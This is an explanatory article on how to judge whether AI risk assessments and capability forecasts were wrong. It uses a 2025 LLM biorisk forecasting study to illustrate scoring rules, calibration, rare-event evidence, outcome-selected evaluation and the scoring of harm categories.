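# What it means for an AI risk assessment or capability forecast to be wrong

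## What does a structured AI risk forecast claim, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened, using rules fixed in advance. Many of its methods come from meteorology, where forecasters issue forecasts daily and usually learn the outcome the next day. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and harder to check. They concern what AI systems will be able to do and what harm may follow, often harm of a kind that has never occurred. One forecast usually combines claims about the type of harm, its probability, its scale and its date. A structured forecast gives a separate value for each of these claims, which are called its attributes. A forecaster can be right about one attribute and badly wrong about another, so it is not very informative to say only that a forecast "was wrong".

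### A forecast of human-caused epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that applies forecasting methods to policy questions. The researchers asked 68 people how large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) might change the risk of an epidemic. Forty-six were experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

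Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They first gave a probability with no special assumptions. They also gave probabilities assuming that LLMs had reached a particular result in tests run in the first quarter of 2026, and with further assumptions about safeguards. The median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

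Participants also said when they expected each result. Most experts placed the capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then compared AI systems with five teams of virologists. OpenAI's model o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts were forecasting in their own field. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% held a doctorate.

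The institute concluded that experts were underestimating current LLMs. That is plainly right about the date of the capability. The forecast about the epidemic can't be judged yet because 2028 has not come, and several other parts of the forecast could still prove accurate or inaccurate.

| Attribute | What the study's typical participant stated | How it could fail while the rest held |
|---|---|---|
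| Hazard type | A human-caused epidemic | The large AI-related harm of 2028 is something else, such as a cyberattack on hospitals |
| Magnitude | More than 100,000 deaths | An epidemic of the right type kills 30,000 people |
| Period | The year 2028 | The epidemic comes in 2027 or 2029 |
| Baseline likelihood | 0.3% a year | The risk was really 3%, or 0.03% |
| Effect of the capability | A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% | AI matches the virologists and the risk hardly moves |
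| Date of the capability | After 2030 | AI matches the virologists in 2025 |

Only the last row has an outcome so far, and it is the outcome in the right-hand column.

The rows are separate but not independent, because the 0.3% already includes a view about timing. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 5% chance of arriving in time, and puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it does and 0.24% if it does not. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. If the forecaster learns that the capability has arrived, the figure rises fivefold to 1.5%, even though their opinions about epidemics have not changed. (The 5% is invented, and the medians of a group need not combine as neatly as one person's probabilities.) A mistake about the date therefore affects the baseline likelihood but not the conditional one. Marking down both the date and the 0.3% partly counts the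 same mistake twice.

### Capability forecasts and risk assessments

The table contains both capability forecasts, which are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, and risk assessments, which are claims about what harm may follow, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The date in the last row is a capability forecast, and nearly everything above it belongs to a risk assessment.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and its questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer presents the test results of its own model, accordingly treats a VCT score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The two are easy to confuse because the tests have alarming names. The report gives expert virologists' accuracy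 on the text-only questions as 21.1%, so a model that outperforms them may still get most of the questions wrong.

Inferring a risk from a test score takes a further argument. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets one out in full for a narrower hazard, epidemics caused by lone attackers. Its model combines six quantities, and several of them, such as the number of deaths once an epidemic has taken off, do not depend on the AI system at all. If future systems crossed certain capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the central estimate of the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without the new capabilities. A more exact test score would do little to narrow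 this range, because so much of the uncertainty comes from quantities the test doesn't measure.

The o3 result showed that a condition in the study had been met years earlier than most participants expected, but not that 1.5% was the right probability under that condition. Capability and risk can even move in different directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 outbreak estimate after seeing a trial of how much LLMs help people with actual lab work.

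### Four ways for a forecast to be wrong

In everyday use, a forecast is wrong when the outcome differs from it, as happened with "After 2030". This definition works for claims that rule something out, but it doesn't work well for probabilities, because a forecaster who gives an epidemic a 1.5% chance has ruled out neither an epidemic nor its absence.

Probabilities can also be wrong by being miscalibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the events happen. If a panel gives a 10% probability to each of 200 different events and 60 of them happen, its "10%" has meant 30% in practice, and readers should adjust for that. Miscalibration can't be detected from any single forecast.

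A forecast may also lack skill, which means it does no better than a simple baseline such as "no change" or the historical average. Even a well-calibrated forecast can lack skill. Someone who looks up how often a type of disaster has occurred and predicts that rate every year may be very well calibrated but adds nothing to the historical record. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) gives a similar example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster predicts the yearly average high temperature every day. The forecasts are unbiased over the year but far off on most days.

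A forecast can also be wrong in the sense that it leads to bad decisions. This is the sense that people outside forecasting tend to care about, and it depends on the user as much as on the forecaster.

*What is a good forecast?*, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), sets out the standard distinction between three types of goodness in forecasts. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts. In this scheme, an outcome that differs from the forecast, miscalibration and lack of skill are all failures of quality, and bad decisions are a failure of value.

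None of the four senses covers consistency, which is whether a published forecast matches what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who privately believes 5% and publishes 1% has done something wrong, even if the event never happens and the 1% looks excellent in hindsight. Brooks and Doswell pointed out that consistency is the only one of Murphy's three types entirely within the forecaster's control, and that it is hard for anyone else to verify. *Forecasting Electricity Prices (2022)* likewise notes that no one can assess consistency directly, because the judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind. This is a concern for AI risk because a forecaster may work for a developer that wants to release a model, or for a campaign that wants to stop it, and either position gives them a reason to publish a number they don't believe.

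A forecast's quality can differ from its value. *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain online, gives two examples. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but is of little use to anyone. A computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each storm in the wrong spot scores poorly on most standard measures, yet it may give a forecaster what they need to warn the public. Murphy argued that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that when people reduce quality to too few measures, a forecast can improve on those measures without becoming more valuable.

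Brooks and Doswell checked 590 high-temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. The human forecasters missed by 2.80°F on average, compared with 3.04°F for an average of two computer-based forecasts, so the human forecasts had higher quality on this measure. Brooks and Doswell left open whether the difference of about a quarter of a degree made anyone in the city better off. They also imagined two forecasters, one who misses by 1° ten times and one who is exactly right nine times and misses by 10° once. Their average miss is the same, but most users would probably prefer the first.

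The biorisk study illustrates the distinction well. Its forecast of the date was poor in quality, but the study as a whole still had value because it identified which test result to look for. A company that relied on the median date and planned its safeguards for 2030 would have been unprepared in 2025. If it had instead used the conditional forecast and resolved to act once a model matched the virologists, it would have acted at the right time. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers similarly used the risk forecasts to decide what to test, running the comparison with human virologists because the forecasts had picked out that result as important.

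### Scoring rules that favour honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better, and the outcome is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Using the plain distance between the probability and the outcome as the penalty would work very badly for rare catastrophes, because it rewards forecasters for calling unlikely events impossible. Suppose a forecaster believes that an epidemic has a 1.5% chance. Reporting 1.5% brings an expected penalty of 0.015 × 0.985 + 0.985 × 0.015, or about 0.030, while reporting zero brings an expected penalty of 0.015. Reporting zero lowers the expected penalty in the same way for any event that the forecaster thinks is possible but less likely than not.

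Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier took up this problem in 1950 and looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The modern requirement uses S(P, Q), the penalty that a forecaster expects after reporting P while believing Q. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, which means that no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) state the same condition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* with the sign reversed, as a reward for the forecaster to maximise, so readers who move between papers need to check whether higher scores are better or worse.

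The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, or (p − y)². If a forecaster in early 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would match the top virology team by the end of that year, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, because AI did match it. Had AI failed, the score would have been 0.01.

Because the Brier score squares the forecaster's error, forecasters have no incentive to report a probability other than the one they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term depends only on the belief, and the first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting q.

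The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the same 10% forecast scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30. It would have scored −ln 0.9 = 0.11 if AI had not matched the team. Like the Brier score, the log score is strictly proper. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. For a date or a quantity, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over every possible cut-off.

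The two rules treat small probabilities very differently:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010000 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1.5% | 0.970 | 0.000225 | 4.20 | 0.015 |
| 0.3% | 0.994 | 0.000009 | 5.81 | 0.003 |

If a large epidemic occurs in 2028, a forecaster who said 0.3% will have a Brier score only 0.024 worse than one who said 1.5%, though the second forecaster considered the event five times as likely. On the log score, the gap is 1.61. A forecaster who said 0% will have a Brier score of 1, barely worse than the others, and an infinite log score.

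The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. For example, suppose forecasters A and B each answer two questions, and only the first event happens. A gave the events probabilities of 1% and 10%, while B gave them 5% and 40%. Added over both questions, A's Brier score is 0.99 and B's is 1.06, while A's log score is 4.71 and B's is 3.51. Lower is better on both, so A does better on the Brier score and B does better on the log score, which penalizes A more heavily for giving only 1% to an event that happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and the only remedy they see is to choose a rule that fits the use.

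One principled way to make that choice uses Murphy's notion of value. Suppose a precaution costs some fraction q of the loss it would prevent. A user who trusts the forecast buys the precaution when the stated probability p is above q. If the event happens, users with a q above p went unprotected, and each lost 1 − q more than necessary. If it does not happen, users with a q below p wasted q. Adding up these avoidable losses over every q between 0 and 1, with equal weight, and doubling the total gives (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not, which is the Brier score. The Brier score therefore measures the avoidable loss a forecast would cause across users whose precautions range evenly from nearly free to nearly as costly as the disaster.

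The log score is the same sum with different weights. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish, give the weight as 1/(q(1 − q)). That is 4 for a precaution that costs half the loss and about 101 for one that costs a hundredth of it. Precautions against a catastrophe mostly cost a small fraction of the loss, since even expensive laboratory safeguards cost little beside 100,000 deaths. The log score therefore seems better suited to the decisions at stake in forecasts like the biorisk study's, where the disagreement is over whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. Its drawback is that a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the total score infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts were.

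## Can one outcome show that a stated probability was wrong?

One outcome can refute a forecast only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%, because any probability in between allows for both outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a large epidemic a 0.3% chance and the epidemic happens. The forecaster can reply that about three in a thousand such forecasts should end this way, and nobody can show from a single case that this wasn't one of the three. According to *Forecast verification*, a single probabilistic forecast is difficult to verify, so meteorologists compare a set of probabilities with a set of outcomes.

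One outcome can still be evidence for one forecast over another. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, some forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 90% chance of winning and others gave her 99%. Donald Trump's victory favoured the 90% forecasts by 10 to 1, because they had given him a 10% chance and the others 1%. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), counts the 99% forecasts among the really bad ones that data can rule out. He also had a reason that didn't depend on the result, since such confidence can come from neglecting well-studied polling errors.

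A likelihood ratio doesn't give the probability that either forecaster is right, because that also depends on how much a reader trusted each of them beforehand. A reader who had trusted the 99% forecasts over the 90% ones by 20 to 1 should still have preferred them by 2 to 1 after the election. The gap between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If an epidemic happens, the gap of 1.61 between the log scores for forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% is the natural logarithm of 5.

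### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

With many forecasts, it becomes possible to separate different kinds of error. Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score has three components. To find them, group the forecasts by stated probability. If there are N forecasts in all, and n of them gave probability p to events that happened with frequency o, then

Brier score = Σ n(p − o)²/N − Σ n(o − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō)

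where each sum runs over the groups and ō is the frequency of the event across all the forecasts. The first term is the calibration error, the second is resolution and the third is uncertainty. Here is an invented forecaster who answered 100 questions about whether AI systems would pass particular tests within a year:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Calibration error | Resolution |
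|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.016 | 0.028 |

The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240, so the Brier score is 0.016 − 0.028 + 0.240 = 0.228. Someone who answered 40% to every question would have scored 0.240, with no calibration error and no resolution. The invented forecaster is miscalibrated in every group but still does better, because the events they rated more likely happened more often. Readers who knew this record could treat the forecaster's 10% as 20%, the 40% as 50% and the 80% as 60%. That would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.212.

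When the same formula is applied to a single forecast, the only group contains one case, so o and ō are both 1 if the event happened and both 0 if it didn't. Resolution and uncertainty are then zero, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. Every forecaster who gave a probability between 0% and 100% looks miscalibrated, including one who stated the right probability.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to evaluate even in large sets. If an event happens in 0.3% of cases, the uncertainty term is only 0.003, and a forecaster who always says 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.003 without knowing anything about the individual cases. *Forecast verification* warns that good Brier scores become easier to get without skill as events become rarer. Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. Suppose a panel gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events and none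 of them happens. That result has a 37% chance if the panel is right and a 13% chance if the true probability is 2%, so it is only weak evidence for 1% over 2%.

### How long would it take to tell 0.3% from 1.5%?

In the 2025 biorisk study, the typical expert's estimates were 0.3% and 1.5% under different assumptions about AI. Suppose instead that two forecasters give these figures as rival estimates of the annual risk of a large epidemic, that this risk is constant, and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. A year without a large epidemic has probability 0.997 under the lower estimate and 0.985 under the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012.

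| Record | Probability if the risk is 0.3% | Probability if the risk is 1.5% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quiet year | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.012 to 1 for the lower estimate |
| 10 quiet years | 97% | 86% | 1.13 to 1 for the lower estimate |
| 50 quiet years | 86% | 47% | 1.8 to 1 for the lower estimate |
| 250 quiet years | 47% | 2.3% | 21 to 1 for the lower estimate |
| 1 year with an epidemic | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 to 1 for the higher estimate |

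A ratio of 20 to 1 is a common standard for strong evidence. Favouring the lower estimate by that much takes about 250 consecutive years without an epidemic, and even if that estimate is exactly right, the chance of such a run is slightly less than half. Evidence for the higher estimate can build up much faster, because one epidemic outweighs about 130 years without one. Two epidemics within 20 years would favour the higher estimate by at least 20 to 1.

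Ten years without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a 1.5% estimate was too high. It is strong evidence against larger estimates such as 50% a year, because ten such years would have only a 0.1% chance at that risk. Nobody will observe 250 comparable years of AI risk, because AI systems and their safeguards change much faster than that.

Even much more frequent events can have too few outcomes to show which forecasters are good. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to tell good election forecasters from bad ones. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. A perfectly informed forecaster who gives the winner an 89% chance, the true probability, would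 need 2,588 years to have the same chance of a better record than a rival who says 85%.

Gelman objects that these calculations use only who won. Forecasters also predict the margin of victory, and he argues that scoring the margin would distinguish a good forecast from a coin toss much sooner. This seems right, and it applies to epidemics too, because a death toll carries more information than whether it passed 100,000. But Gelman agrees with Grimmer and his colleagues that there will never be enough elections to choose between reasonable forecasts on accuracy alone.

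### What happens when people check forecasts only after disasters?

Forecasters usually get the most public attention after a disaster. An earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a general problem. If people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, then "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and a skilled forecaster will look bad.

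A simulation of 10,000 observations demonstrated the problem. Each observation combined a signal that a good forecaster can see with noise that nobody can predict. The "perfect" forecaster reports the signal. The "unconditional" forecaster ignores it and always predicts the long-run average. The "extremist" sees the signal but always adds 2.5 to it, which is a very large error on this scale.

| Forecaster | Average miss, all cases | Average miss, highest 5% of observations |
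|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster performs worst overall but best when only the extreme cases are counted. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when the forecasts were full probability distributions scored with the log score or the CRPS. The reversal disappeared when the signal was strong enough, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict, which probably include AI catastrophes.

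The log score and the CRPS are proper when every case counts, but any proper score becomes improper if cases are selected by their outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an epidemic has probability q and reports p. If people score the forecast every year, the forecaster expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. If people score it only when an epidemic happens, the expected penalty is just the first term, q(1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 1 whatever the forecaster believes, so someone who believes the probability is 0.3% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 100%.

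Weaker selection has a smaller effect. If an epidemic year counts W times as much as a quiet year, the best report is Wq/(Wq + 1 − q). With W at 100, a forecaster who believes 0.3% does best to report 23%. Selection can also bias reports downward. If critics bring up old warnings only in quiet years, the forecaster's expected penalty is (1 − q)p², which is lowest at a report of 0%. Because no AI system has caused an epidemic so far, this second kind of selection may currently be more tempting in debates about AI risk.

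Lerch and colleagues conclude that scoring all the available cases is arguably the only remedy. A reader can safely group cases by forecast, as in the table of 100 questions above, and look at every occasion on which someone said 80%, but it is not safe to select cases by outcome, such as only those in which the event happened.

People who care mostly about extreme events can use a weighted version of the CRPS, which gives more weight to the Brier scores at high cut-offs, such as 100,000 deaths. It still includes every case, whether or not a disaster happened, and it remains proper. In the simulation it put the extremist back in last place. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) recommend this score for dangerous weather and apply it to Swiss forecasts of extreme heat in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*.

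Weighting can't make up for missing events, though. When no observation in the record passes the cut-off, the forecaster who gave the extreme region the least probability gets the best score, even if they badly underestimated the danger. If the record contains no AI catastrophe, every forecaster who takes the risk seriously will score worse than one who dismisses it.

### Does a good record on other questions help?

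Pooling many questions gives more outcomes to check. A forecaster who has answered hundreds of questions about AI has a record that others can check, and it seems natural to trust their estimated probability of a catastrophe more if that record is good. But few forecasts in this field have known outcomes yet, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

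Pooling also requires the questions to be reasonably independent. Suppose a forecaster answers N questions in each of T years, and their successes within any one year have correlation ρ. Grimmer and colleagues show that the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single result. More questions shrink the first term but do nothing to the second. If ρ is 0.3, fifty questions from one year are worth about as much as three independent ones, and a thousand questions are worth hardly more. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because one unexpectedly strong model can settle dozens of questions about test results in the same direction.

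The hardest assumption to defend is that skill on common events carries over to rare ones. There is some evidence that skill carries over between subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial in which novices attempted biology tasks with or without help from LLMs. Superforecasters, whose records came from other subjects, predicted the results more accurately than virologists did, but the groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant.

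The researchers could learn much less about the risk of an outbreak from participants' accuracy about the trial. The 15 most accurate participants gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. Among these 15, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold range. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, there was also no clear link between participants' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risk.

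A good average Brier score is probably weak evidence of accuracy on rare events, because the score barely penalises errors in small probabilities. Stating 1.5% when the true probability is 0.3% adds only (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144, to the expected score. A forecaster could make this fivefold error on every rare event and still have an excellent average, since errors on ordinary questions are hundreds of times larger. Grimmer and colleagues similarly doubt that a good record in sports or congressional races is much evidence of skill in presidential elections, which pose different difficulties. *Forecast verification* warns that pooled results are weighted towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather, and can overstate skill.

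### What can precursor events show?

Another approach is to score events that are more common than the catastrophe but lie on the way to it. Suppose that a serious precursor, such as an attempt to make a dangerous virus with an AI system's help, leads to a large epidemic one time in twenty. A forecaster who puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% should then expect a precursor in 6% of years, and one who says 1.5% should expect it in 30% of years. A year without a precursor favours the lower estimate by 0.94/0.70, or about 1.34. Ten such years in a row give a ratio of about 20 to 1, instead of the 250 years needed when only epidemics count. (All of these precursor figures are invented.)

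Counting precursors shortens the wait for evidence only if both forecasters accept that one precursor in twenty becomes an epidemic. If they agree that precursors happen in 6% of years but disagree about how often one becomes an epidemic, no number of precursor-free years will show which forecast is better.

The laboratory trial gave forecasters evidence about a precursor to the outbreak. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only internet access to complete all three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had LLMs. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. When 65 of the forecasters later gave new estimates of the outbreak risk, 26 had lowered theirs, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

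The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what the forecasters would believe if a repeat of the trial in 2026 came out differently. If 25% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, against 5% of those without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of those with LLMs succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Collecting these answers in advance stops forecasters from deciding only after a surprising result that the trial never mattered. A trial of this kind can check the predicted success rates, but it can't test the forecast that a 25% success rate would mean a 0.7% risk of an outbreak.

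### Betting against the forecaster

A sceptic can also test a series of probabilities by betting against them. In the method of Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, the sceptic starts with, say, $1 of imaginary money and stakes all of it in each round at the odds that the forecast implies. If the forecaster says p and the sceptic believes s, the sceptic's money grows or shrinks by a factor of s/p when the event happens and (1 − s)/(1 − p) when it doesn't. If the forecaster is right, the expected factor is

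p × s/p + (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(1 − p) = s + (1 − s) = 1

so the sceptic can't expect to make money. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most one in twenty, and a sceptic who does so has strong evidence against the forecaster. Statisticians call the accumulated money an e-value.

For forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5%, these factors are the same likelihood ratios as before. A sceptic who believes 1.5% has 89 cents of a starting dollar left after ten quiet years, and an epidemic multiplies their money by five. Betting therefore extracts no more information from a short record. Its main advantage is that the sceptic can check the results at any time and stop whenever they like, while ordinary significance tests require a sample size fixed in advance. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, a standard test that should have raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time did so 12% of the time when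 the user checked at three points and stopped at a significant result. This protection is useful for AI forecasts because people reconsider them after every major model release. The bets also remain valid if the forecaster changes the probability every year or the years aren't independent. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the approach to forecasts that give a whole distribution.

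The betting method usually needs more data than an ordinary test to detect the same error, and the sceptic must name an alternative probability. A badly chosen alternative can hide a real mistake. If the forecaster says 0.3%, the truth is 1.5% and the sceptic bets on 30%, the sceptic loses about 30% of their money in every quiet year and will almost certainly go broke, even though they were right that 0.3% was too low. Spreading the money over several alternatives reduces this danger. When forecasts take years to settle, a sceptic who wants to stop may also still have bets outstanding.

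Henzi and Ziegel tried the method on rain forecasts for four European airports. They tested whether a model that used extra information about uncertainty gave better warnings of very heavy rain one day ahead than a model that didn't. Each airport had between 72 and 116 relevant cases. They found decisive evidence of a benefit in Brussels, but no sign of one in Frankfurt, London or Zurich. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have far fewer cases.

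The economist Rajiv Sethi, whom Gelman consulted, pointed to a related test. A simulated trader uses a model's probabilities to bet in a prediction market, and the trader's profit measures the model's accuracy. The test requires a market on the event the model forecasts, and it compares the model with the market's prices instead of with a chosen alternative.

Bets on precursors could pay off within a few years. Suppose the forecaster gives precursors a 6% chance each year, a sceptic gives them 30%, and they occur in three of the first eight years. The sceptic's $1 becomes about $29, which is strong evidence against the 6%. The forecaster could accept this and still keep the 0.3% estimate for an epidemic by deciding that a precursor leads to an epidemic one time in a hundred instead of one in twenty.

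## Did the forecast name the right kind of harm?

A probability can be scored only if it is clear which event it refers to. For a single event, such as a large epidemic, this requires defining the event. Many AI risk assessments cover a long list of harms, from fraud to biological weapons, so a forecaster can also be wrong about which of them happens. The right scoring method depends mainly on whether the harms are mutually exclusive.

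### Formulas for scoring the type of harm

Suppose forecasters predict what will cause the next pandemic, so that exactly one answer will be right. Each forecaster gives every category k a probability p, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The Brier score then becomes

Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the category that happened and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who says 60% influenza, 30% coronavirus and 10% something else scores 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86 if a coronavirus causes the pandemic. The log score is −ln 0.3, or 1.20.

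Most AI harms don't exclude one another, since a country can suffer a cyberattack and a wave of fraud in the same year. Here it makes more sense to treat each harm as a separate yes-or-no forecast and average the Brier scores over all K harms:

Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²/K

The probabilities no longer need to add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives a cyberattack 20%, a wave of fraud 70% and an epidemic 1%, and all but the epidemic happen, the average squared error is 0.243. Adding seven far-fetched harms at 1% each, none of which happens, lowers it to 0.073. These averages are comparable only between forecasters who used the same list. They also don't account for whether harms tend to occur together. Scoring that would require a probability for every combination, and 24 harms have almost 17 million combinations.

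When the outcome is a coronavirus pandemic, neither formula gives a forecast of an influenza pandemic more credit than a forecast of a flood, but a score based on a tree of broader and narrower types can. If a forecast names one type, a simple score is m/D, where D is the number of levels in the tree and m is the number of levels, counting from the top, on which forecast and outcome agree. With the levels "disease", "pandemic" and "influenza", the influenza forecast gets 2/3 because it matches the outcome on the first two. The scoring for EMBERS, a system that forecast civil unrest in Latin America, used tiered credit of this kind.

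For probabilities, the equivalent is to add up Brier scores over every branch v of the tree:

Σ wᵥ(Pᵥ − yᵥ)²

Pᵥ is the total probability of all the types on branch v, yᵥ is 1 if the outcome lies on that branch and 0 otherwise, and the weights wᵥ are positive numbers fixed in advance. The score is proper because reporting one's true probabilities minimises the expected penalty on each branch. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to influenza and 20% to a coronavirus, while another gives 80% to a flood and 20% to a coronavirus. If a coronavirus pandemic happens, both score 1.28 on the flat list. Adding a "pandemic" branch with a weight of 1 leaves the first forecaster's score unchanged and raises the second's to 1.92. A tree is useful when near misses have practical value, such as when preparing for one kind of pandemic would help with another.

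### How the list of categories affects the verdict

A forecast that names only a broad category of harm is easy to get right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions) and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of larger social systems. A forecaster who predicts that the next major AI disaster will involve misuse would be right whether it was a bank fraud, an attack on a power grid or an engineered virus, though these call for very different defences. Grey and Segerie also expect most real AI risks to combine several causes. If so, forecasters who use mutually exclusive categories would need to agree beforehand on a rule for assigning a mixed event to one of them.

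When the harm that occurs is missing from a forecast's list, the score depends on what the forecaster meant by leaving it out. Suppose a forecaster gives influenza 60% and a coronavirus 40%, and the next pandemic comes from some other virus. If the missing category counts as 0%, the Brier score is 1.52 and the log score is infinite. But the forecaster may have meant only that influenza was more likely than a coronavirus, in which case the forecast didn't cover other viruses and can't be scored on this outcome.

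The usual remedy is to add "something else" to the list. If the forecaster gives it 10% and scales the other figures down to 54% and 36%, the log score is 2.30 instead of infinite when an unlisted virus is the cause, but the score is 0.105 worse when a listed virus is.

"Something else" is the broadest category, so a forecaster who gives it 90% may score well while saying almost nothing about which harm to expect. Results for this category should be reported separately. If forecasters give it 10% on average and it happens 30% of the time, their lists are too short. A harm can also become unlisted when the list changes, as persuasion did when OpenAI removed it from the categories its safety framework tracks.

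### What did 272 experts predict about 24 AI risks?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study's 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 documented risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

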